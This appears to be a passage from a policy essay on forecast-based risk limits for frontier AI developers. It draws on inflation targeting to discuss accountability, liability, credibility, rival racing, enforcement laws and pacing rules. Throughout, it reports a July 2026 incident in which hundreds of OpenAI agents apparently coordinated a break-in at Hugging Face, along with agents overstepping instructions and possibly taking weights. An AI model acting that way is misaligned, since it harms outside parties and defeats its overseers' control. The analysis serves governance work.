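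Some of the evidence would have supported a high estimate. OpenAI's technical report on the incident lists two earlier warnings: agents had communicated with one another in unexpected ways in May, and had compromised a piece of internal software in early July, causing an outage. By May, METR had also catalogued 44 incidents of agents knowingly overstepping their instructions, according to the careers and research organisation 80,000 Hours.

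Other evidence would have been falsely reassuring. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* points out that OpenAI disclosed that earlier models had hit the same obstacle and given up. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* shows that GPT-5.6 Sol's hacking ability was far above the previous trend, so a panel that extrapolated from older models would have underestimated it.

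Experts might have underestimated the danger even with good access. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra lists five things she was wrong about when she joined the investigation, after the break-in was public. For instance, she had assumed that a few agents had escaped separately and that they were after the answers. A panel that pictured only lone agents would probably have given a break-in a lower probability, though it could have forecast one without foreseeing a coordinated attack by 700 agents.

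No one appears to have published a forecast of an event like the Hugging Face attack beforehand. The closest is a RAND Forecasting Initiative question about an AI cyberattack attributed to a state by 1 July 2026, which forecasters gave a 4% chance. It resolved as "no". The Hugging Face attack would not have counted even with a later deadline, because no state was behind it and the question excluded data breaches that didn't disrupt operations.

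Since then, 14 forecasters on the Metaculus question *Will the Hugging Face incident swarm be confirmed* have given a 7% chance of confirmation before 2027 that the agents had taken the weights of any OpenAI model. Cotra expects that within six months of her August post, frontier agents will probably be able to set up a hidden, unauthorised operation inside an AI company. Her forecast is about what agents could do, so it would be hard to score unless someone tested them for that ability.

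### Who answers for what

When the outcome is bad even though the forecast met the target, each party should answer for the part it controlled. Suppose OpenAI had promised to keep the risk from its tests below 2%, and a panel had estimated the risk of the July tests at 1%.

| What investigators find | Who answers for it | How it could have happened in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The developer withheld evidence | The developer | The panel never heard that agents had communicated in May |
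| The developer departed from its plan | The developer | It ran far more agents than the plan allowed |
| The panel had the evidence and reasoned badly | The panel | It knew about the messages in May and assumed there would be no more |
| The question did not cover the harm | Whoever wrote the question | It was only about released models |
| The forecast was sound, and the harm happened anyway | Whoever set the limit | This was the one time in a hundred |

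The penalties should differ for each party. A developer that hides evidence or ignores a forecast has broken the agreement, and a fine or a halt to its tests would be reasonable. Fining the panel for a disaster would be a mistake, because its members would protect themselves by exaggerating every risk. They should have to publish their reasoning and full record, and lose the job if that record is bad enough. Whoever set the limit should have to defend it in public or lower it.

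The last two rows of the table are the easiest to forget. In Britain the government sets the inflation target and the Bank of England tries to meet it, so a minister can't blame the Bank for the choice of 2%. A developer that writes its own forecast question and chooses its own limit should answer for both. Otherwise it could promise very little, keep its promise, and blame the panel when something went wrong.

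Sweden's parliament has used a similar division. Its finance committee hired two foreign economists, Giavazzi and Mishkin, to judge the Riksbank's first decade of inflation targeting (*An Evaluation of Swedish Monetary Policy between 1995 and 2005*, 2006). The committee asked them separately whether the target was well formulated, whether the bank had met it, and how good its forecasting methods and decision-making were. It also asked about the consequences of the Riksbank having chosen its own target. An AI developer's board could commission a similar review every few years, though a regulator or legislature would be a better client.

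No one can be held accountable unless someone can find out what happened. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, and OpenAI gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free access to its models. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they say they noted any other removal that was important to their conclusions. There was so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

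The investigators also admit that they worried a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected some of their editing, though they stand by their findings. A panel that had approved the tests would have its own reasons to go easy on the developer, or on itself, so it shouldn't investigate a miss. One commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, the version of the report posted on the forum LessWrong, wants the law to force companies to accept investigations once an incident passes a set level of severity, on the model of the NTSB, the American agency that investigates plane crashes.

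METR has asked for independent investigations that go further than its own. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, these would examine whether particular training runs had encouraged the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would work. The findings would affect how responsibility is divided, since a panel can't be expected to allow for a training flaw that the developer knew about and didn't mention.

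### What a single disaster proves

A disaster after a 1% forecast doesn't show that the forecast was wrong. If a panel correctly assigns a 1% chance to each of 100 independent harms, there is still a 63% chance that at least one of them will happen.

How much a disaster should change people's minds depends on how bad they thought the panel might be. Suppose outsiders are 90% sure that the true risk is 1%, and allow a 10% chance that the panel is hopeless and the risk is really 20%. After a disaster, the probability that the panel is hopeless is

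$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.20}{0.1 \times 0.20 + 0.9 \times 0.01} \approx 69\%$$

That would be a good reason to replace the panel. But if the worst they feared was a true risk of 3%, the same calculation gives only a 25% chance that the panel was wrong, and they should still think it was probably right. A single disaster can therefore help identify a terrible forecaster but can't distinguish a good one from a mediocre one. A quiet year is even weaker evidence, since it would lower the probability that the panel is hopeless only from 10% to about 8%. This fits with the very large number of cases needed to check forecasts of rare events.

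The panel's reasons are easier to check than its number. If the panel had put the risk of the July tests at 1% because the agents couldn't communicate with each other, the first messages on 8 July would have disproved that reason three days before the attack. If the developer had been watching for them, it could have stopped the tests. A forecast should therefore come with a short list of observations that would invalidate it, and the developer should have to stop and ask for a new forecast if it sees any of them.

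### Why someone should still have to pay

If the forecast was sound and the developer kept its commitments, even assigning blame perfectly does not compensate the victims. The simplest remedy is liability, a legal duty to pay for the damage. Liability would also cover harms that nobody thought to ask the panel about.

Liability gives the developer a reason to keep reducing the risk after it falls below the limit. Suppose a break-in would do $20 million of damage and the forecast puts its probability at 1.5%. Under a 2% limit alone, the developer gains nothing from a safeguard that would cut the risk to 0.5%. If the developer has to pay for the damage, the safeguard reduces its expected bill from $300,000 to $100,000, so the safeguard is worth buying at any price under $200,000.

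The duty would have to apply whether or not the developer intended harm. In Straight Arrow News' *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the security expert Marcus Hutchins says the law on hacking by AI is still unclear, and that the offence depends on knowingly breaking into a site. OpenAI may not have intended its agents to attack Hugging Face. A rule that depended on intent would rarely cover cases where agents acted against their instructions.

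A good compromise would be for the developer to pay for the damage even if it kept its forecast-based commitment, but to face additional penalties only if it hid evidence, departed from its plan or ignored the limit. Excusing it from payment whenever it kept the commitment would make a low forecast even more valuable to it, and so increase the pressure on the panel. Limiting the additional penalties keeps some reward for honesty without making the victims bear the cost of bad luck.

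Liability works badly for the largest harms. A company worth $300 billion that caused $1 trillion of damage could pay at most 30% of it, so even the threat of bankruptcy would make it take less than a third of the harm into account. If the disaster killed enough people, there might be no working court to hear a claim. For break-ins, a developer could reasonably rely on liability and use the forecast as an early warning. For a pandemic or an AI takeover, the limit on the forecast has to be the main safeguard, even though nobody can check the forecast for these harms.

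## Whether anyone would believe the commitment

A risk limit can prevent a pandemic or an AI takeover only if the developer still respects it when doing so becomes expensive. The commitment is credible to the extent that outsiders expect the developer to keep it, and their expectations show in what they forecast, pay or do. Economists have looked for evidence of central banks' credibility in bond prices and surveys.

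### What central banks gained

If investors believe a central bank's inflation target, this month's news shouldn't change the inflation they expect ten years from now. A jump in factory orders may raise inflation next year, but if the bank keeps its promise, it will have brought inflation back to target long before the ten years are up.

Gürkaynak, Levin and Swanson (2010), in *Does Inflation Targeting Anchor Long-Run Inflation Expectations?*, tested this with government bonds. They used the gap between the yields on ordinary and inflation-protected bonds as a rough market forecast of inflation, and checked whether the forecast for the distant future moved when economic news came out. It clearly moved in the United States, which had no official inflation target at the time, but not in Sweden, which had one. In Britain it moved about as much as in the United States until 1997, and then stopped.

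Britain introduced an inflation target, published forecasts and central bank independence at different times, which helps to separate their effects. The government announced the target in October 1992, and the Bank of England began publishing inflation forecasts a few months later, but the chancellor still set the interest rate. For more than four years after that, news still changed investors' view of inflation in the distant future. That changed after the government handed control of interest rates to the Bank in May 1997. Britain is only one country, and a new government had just taken office, but its experience suggests that the target and the forecasts achieved little while a politician could overrule the forecasters.

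Publishing forecasts seems to have some effect of its own. *Do Central Bank Forecasts Influence Private Agents?* (Hubert, 2015) found that central banks' inflation forecasts influenced private ones in Britain, Canada, Japan, Sweden and Switzerland. However, a private forecaster might follow the central bank because it has more economists, even if she doubts it will hit its target.

Ball and Sheridan (2005) found no clear benefit from inflation targeting once they allowed for where each country started. In *Does Inflation Targeting Matter?*, they compared seven rich countries that adopted targets in the early 1990s with thirteen that didn't. Inflation fell and became steadier in both groups. It improved more in the countries with targets, but those countries had started with worse inflation, and unusually bad results tend to improve anyway.

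The bond-market evidence and this result can both be right. The United States and Germany had no such target in the 1990s, but the public had seen their central banks accept recessions to bring inflation down. A target may help more where people have less reason to trust the central bank. *Inflation Targeting in Emerging Economies* (Gonçalves and Salles, 2008) applied the same method to 36 emerging economies and found that inflation fell further in those that had adopted targets, though countries that adopt a target may also be reforming their economies in other ways. AI developers have short records too, so a public commitment may help them in a similar way.

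The inflation of 2021 and 2022 was a severe test of inflation targets, and long-run expectations mostly stayed stable. American inflation peaked at 9.1%, but in the University of Michigan's survey, households' expectations for the next five to ten years stayed close to 3%. In the euro area, inflation peaked at 10.6%, while professional forecasters surveyed by the ECB never expected more than about 2.2% five years ahead. This can't show how much the targets contributed, because by then nearly every rich country had one. Expectations can also rise without a surge in inflation. In April 2025, after the United States announced large tariffs, the Michigan long-run figure jumped to 4.4%, although inflation was 2.3%.

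Forecasters could run a similar test on an AI developer. Suppose the developer promises to keep the risk of a break-in at or below 2% a year, and a rival's research then shows that agents are much better at hacking than anyone thought. If outsiders believe the promise, they may raise their forecasts for the next few months, but they won't raise them for three years ahead, because they expect the developer to have responded by then. If the three-year forecast jumps from 2% to 8%, they don't believe the promise. For this test, forecasters would have to allow for the developer changing its plans, whereas the panel's forecasts assume a fixed release plan.

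### Why people believed the banks

Central banks had four advantages that helped people to believe them, and an AI company has little of any of them.

The first is a legal mandate. The Bank of England can't change its inflation target. Only the government can, and it has done so once since 1997, in 2003. Anthropic issued five versions of its safety policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Some revisions may have been improvements, but a reader of the February version had no assurance that it would last until the summer.

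A central bank also has no competitor in its own currency. If the Federal Reserve lets American inflation rise, the Bank of England can still keep British inflation at 2%. But an AI developer that holds back a model may lose customers and staff to a company that doesn't.

Inflation figures come out every month, so the public soon notices when a central bank drifts from its target. But outsiders would need more than a hundred cases to detect that a forecast of break-ins by AI agents was only a third of the true rate.

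The last advantage is a long record that includes hard decisions. In the early 1980s, the Federal Reserve kept interest rates very high even as unemployment rose above 10%, which did more to persuade people of its commitment than any announcement could have. An AI developer could build a similar record by repeatedly holding back valuable models because of forecasts. Without such a record, outsiders look for other motives. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that Anthropic's call in June for AI companies to slow down came days after it had reportedly filed to sell shares to the public.

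Of these four advantages, a developer can acquire a legal obligation and a record. It can't make its competitors disappear.

### Rivals that may not follow

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He said, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

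Anthropic's competitor-contingent commitments, the if-then promises in its policy's appendix, are meant for this situation. But they depend on Anthropic knowing what its rivals are doing, and it expects that it often won't know, so they may rarely apply.

Anthropic's reason for not going further is that pausing alone could make the world less safe, partly because the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen".

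A lone pause would raise the total risk only if it made rivals dangerous enough to outweigh the risk it removed. Suppose a careful developer has a 1% annual risk of causing some disaster and two rivals have 3% each. If the risks are independent, the total is about 6.9%. If the careful developer stops, its 1% disappears, so the total would rise only if each rival's risk went up by more than about half a percentage point. That could happen if, for instance, the rivals hired its researchers to build stronger models, or nobody shared safety methods with them any more. A developer that uses this argument against pausing alone should have to estimate how much its rivals' risk would increase.

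*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three identical companies racing towards AI that surpasses human experts. In the main scenario, each company puts half its computing power into making models more capable, and the chance of a catastrophe is 75%, a figure taken from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If one company almost stops this research, the others slow down somewhat, and the chance falls to 57%. If a common rule makes all three slow down as much as that company did, the chance falls to 6%.

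In this model, a lone pause reduces the risk, but only by about a quarter as much as a common rule would. The model doesn't settle the argument with Anthropic, because it assumes that all the companies are equally dangerous and do a fixed amount of safety work. Anthropic's case depends on its being safer than the companies that would take its place.

The model also shows why each company would want to break a common promise. Let $V$ be the reduction in cumulative danger from one more month of delay. With $N$ companies, a company that is racing accepts the delay only if

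$$V \ge Nr + \kappa(N-1)\pi$$

where $r$ is the monthly discount rate, $\pi$ is the share of the industry's value that goes to the winner, and $\kappa$ measures how much a head start improves the odds of winning. Under a common rule, the companies would accept the delay whenever $V \ge r$.

With Gan's numbers, the first threshold is 3 × 0.25% + 0.075 × 2 × 0.5, or about 8.3%, and the second is 0.25%. A company in the race therefore turns down delays that would benefit all three, because it bears only a third of the danger it adds and would risk losing the prize by waiting. Gan chose $\kappa$ to make the companies race as fast as he assumed, so the 8.3% is only illustrative. When he starts from a 25% chance of catastrophe, the first threshold falls to 1.7%, still about seven times the second.

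The standard reply to Anthropic's argument is that any developer could use it to justify continuing. Each can believe that its rivals would be less careful, but they can't all be right. An outside panel with access to several companies could at least test this belief by forecasting the risk from each. If the panel put Anthropic's risk at 3% and its rivals' at 1%, Anthropic would have a much weaker reason to continue.

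A forecast could also change what the companies want to do. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms whose profits both end if a disaster happens. The danger grows as the more advanced firm's technology moves further ahead of what safety measures can handle. When the danger is low, both firms race. When it is high enough, restraint is an equilibrium and both firms racing is not, even without a regulator. In between, either can be an equilibrium, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

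A high forecast that both firms trusted could partly replace an agreement, although a low one would encourage them to race. This applies only to disasters that would ruin the firms themselves. A break-in at another company, for example, wouldn't end a developer's profits.

The firms also need to see what their rivals are doing. In the same model, restraint is harder to sustain if a firm can hide its progress until it releases a product. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh consider firms that prefer to stop if and only if their rival stops. If each sees the other's decision immediately, a firm can stop, knowing that its rival will respond. If the news travels slowly enough, or the firms distrust each other enough, both may race until disaster strikes. But faster news doesn't always help, because when trust is middling, a firm may prefer to wait until it has seen its rival stop.

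### A limit for the whole industry

One way to deal with rivals would be to limit the combined forecast risk from all frontier developers. The public cares about this total, and no company could meet the limit just by letting a rival take the risk. But a company could exceed the limit because of another company's model, and each could say that another should cut back.

Suppose six companies agree to keep the total chance of a break-in at or below 6% a year. A panel puts one company's risk at 4% and the other five at 0.8% each, so the total chance is about 7.8%. The five will expect the sixth to act. The sixth may reply that its model is more useful than theirs, or that five small cuts would be fairer than one big one. Without a rule for sharing out the reductions, each company can claim to support the limit without reducing its own risk.

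The simplest rule gives each company a limit of 1%, which keeps the total just under 6%. The sixth company then has to cut its risk from 4% to 1%, and the rest can carry on. A company with one small product would get the same limit as a company with hundreds of millions of users, so the companies might prefer to trade their allowances. A careful company could then sell the 0.2 points it didn't need. Trading would reward safety, but it would also give every company another reason to seek a low forecast.

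*Coordinated Pausing*, an older proposal, would have a developer pause some of its work when its model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Other developers would pause related work when they heard about it, and all would resume only once safety precautions were in place. In the voluntary version, only public pressure holds the companies to this. A high forecast could trigger the same response, but the five careful companies would have to pause because of the sixth company's risk. That would be reasonable if they were all about to build something similar, but hard to justify if the sixth company had only left out a monitor.

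A limit that looks strict for one company can also be loose for an industry. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggest that a government might require each company to incur less than a 1% existential risk per month. If three companies each ran a 1% risk every month for a year, the chance of a catastrophe would be about 30%. The 1% is only an example, but anyone choosing a limit should first calculate the combined risk across all companies and months.

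An industry-wide forecast works best as a warning, with a separate limit for each company. It could also make Anthropic's competitor-contingent commitments usable. Anthropic now has to judge for itself whether its leading rivals have contained catastrophic risk. It could instead promise to keep its own risk below 1% as long as a panel with access to all the leading developers estimated that each of the others was below 1% too. The promise would still lapse if a rival refused the panel access, and a Chinese developer very likely would refuse. But outsiders would know exactly when the promise applied, and could blame the company that ended it.

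### What could enforce the commitment

A developer can make its promise more believable by setting up a penalty for breaking it. There are several ways to do this, and the penalties vary widely.

| Means | Status in early December 2026 | What the developer could lose |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeated violations |
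| EU AI Act, with its code of practice | The AI Office has had the power to fine these developers since August 2026 | Up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's suit against OpenAI | Filed on 16 November 2026 | Whatever the court decides |
| A contract | No known contract contains a limit on forecast risk | The sum in the contract |
| A deposit | No developer appears to have made one | The deposit |

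California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to comply with it. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own practices while giving government bodies the means to check them. Illinois has also passed a law on safety frameworks and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The California and New York laws apply to the largest companies, those with annual revenue of at least $500 million, according to Lawfare.

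A developer that put a forecast-based commitment in its Californian framework would break the law if it ignored the panel. This is the easiest way available to give the commitment legal force, but it has two gaps. A fine of $1 million would hardly deter a company that stood to lose $10 million from a delay. The company could also rewrite the framework, since the law only requires it to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A developer could partly close the second gap by stating in the framework that any loosening of the limit takes effect only after a year. Nobody has tested whether California could enforce such a clause.

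The EU could fine a company with $50 billion in revenue up to $1.5 billion, which is large enough to matter. But the code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it in 2025. Signatories also write their own criteria for acceptable risk. If a signatory broke its risk limit, the AI Office could treat that as evidence that the company hadn't followed its own framework, but it couldn't make a company adopt the limit.

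California's suit alleges that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). If a panel had put the risk of such an attack at 5% and the company had gone ahead, its lawyers would struggle to argue that nobody could have foreseen it. Such a forecast would help enforce a commitment a company had already made, but the legal risk might also deter other companies from ever asking for one. A law could reduce this problem by requiring forecasts from every large developer.

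A developer could promise its customers, insurers or lenders by contract that it would stay within the limit, without depending on a regulator. But a customer who lost nothing when the developer broke the promise could claim little, and American and English courts may refuse to enforce a fixed payment that looks like a punishment. An insurer would have a better reason to check, because it would have to pay for a break-in, and it could cancel the cover if the forecast went above 2%.

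The developer could also place money with an independent trustee, who would give it away if the developer released a model above the limit. To deter a breach, the expected loss must exceed what the developer would gain from it. If a delay would cost $10 million and there is an 80% chance that someone would notice a breach, the deposit must be more than $12.5 million. For a flagship model whose delay would cost $1 billion, it must be more than $1.25 billion. The money shouldn't go to the panel or to a rival, as either could then profit from a high forecast. The developer should lose the deposit only if it ignores the forecast. Losing it because of a high forecast would give the developer another reason to pressure the panel.

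Federal law could remove the state-level options. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a bipartisan draft that would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that the draft would also bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A Senate draft would also override state AI laws, but *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that it would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models.

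Neither draft has become law. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive November's midterm elections but thinks a federal standard is possible. The content of any replacement would matter as much as the removal of the state laws. A forecast-based commitment needs methods of measurement, thresholds and assessors, but the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises OpenAI's proposed federal framework for specifying these far less fully than pre-emption.

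### Limiting the pace instead

Some developers now favour a rule that needs no forecast. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier of AI. He rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first.

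Under Amodei's proposed speed limit, a company that trained a much more capable model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build future models, and a government agency could extend the wait. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. It has also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) presents the gap between 14 days and the recommended 60 to 90 as a sign of pressure from investors. Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November.

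Critics have used the AI Futures Project's modelling to estimate how much delay these measures would cause (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*; Gould and Bostock, 2026, *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*).

| Measure | Lifland: delay to full automation of AI research | Gould and Bostock: delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | 37 days |
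| 60-day wait | About 2 months, for a wait of 60 to 90 days | 126 days |

Lifland estimates that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues. The waiting periods also add little delay, because researchers carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. In an earlier essay, Amodei hoped that pacing would provide an extra year or two.

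Lifland still welcomes the 14-day wait as useful practice but wants a longer one. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, dismisses the offer. He compares the AI race to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the only safe choice is to stop the car.

A fixed delay doesn't depend on how dangerous a model is. Suppose a developer finishes two models, and a panel puts the risk of using them at 0.5% and 8%. Under a 60-day wait, the developer could use both after 60 days, even if nobody had made the second one safer. Under a 2% limit on the forecast, it could use the first immediately but would have to hold back the second until its forecast fell within the limit.

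Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, describes this as a choice between a fixed rule, which settles the dates but leaves the risk uncertain, and a limit on risk, which leaves the dates uncertain. In his scenario, staying under the risk limit delays development by 25 months if safety research is half as productive as he assumes in his main case, and by 52 months if it is a quarter as productive. Few companies would keep a promise that turned out to require a four-year delay, so a developer should say in advance how long a delay it is prepared to accept.

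Fixed delays can even increase the danger. In Gan's scenario, if safety research achieves nothing, a long lag on the models that companies use for research raises the chance of catastrophe by about 17 percentage points, because the world spends more time with highly capable models that nobody knows how to control. Anthropic's two weeks would have a much smaller effect, but the value of any delay depends on what people do with the time. Amodei says Anthropic used its training delay to move staff into security and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

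*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) gives a theoretical argument for a limit that changes with the evidence. Koh and Sanguanmoo model a regulator facing a company that knows more about its technology and is keener to take risks. The regulator caps the speed of expansion at the rate it would choose itself, given what it knows, and raises or lowers the cap as it learns more. The company may go slower. They prove that no other policy gives the public a better guarantee in the worst case, whatever the company knows and however much it likes risk.

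They also show that, of all the policies with this guarantee, only the adaptive speed limit is time-consistent, meaning the regulator would never later prefer to replace it. But the proof assumes a single company with no rivals, and a regulator that wants what the public wants and can enforce the limit. A developer that sets its own limit still has a reason to loosen it when a release becomes valuable.

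A forecast is one way to make a speed limit respond to evidence, but the people who suggested this now advise against relying on it. In August, Lifland and colleagues wrote that their best guess at the ideal system was a risk threshold judged by outside assessors, but warned that it would take time to prepare and that a bad or incompetent government could more easily abuse subjective assessments. By December, Lifland was arguing that companies and governments should first limit the computing power used for AI research, because risk is still so difficult to measure.

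A fixed delay is attractive mainly because nobody has to agree on a probability. There is no panel to pressure, no question to word conveniently, and no forecast that depends on how the developer will react to it. An evaluator inside the company can check when training finished and when researchers started using the model. Anthropic still has some discretion, because its rule covers only models that advance the frontier and the company decides which ones do.

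The two designs also work well together. A developer could wait at least 14 days after training each new model before using it, and get a forecast from the panel during that time. If the forecast was 2% or less, the developer could start using the model on day 15. If it was higher, the wait would continue until a revised plan met the limit. This rule would cover use inside the company, which a promise about releases leaves out, and would give the panel time to study the model before thousands of agents were running on it. Even if the panel's forecasts were worthless, the developer would still have to wait the two weeks.
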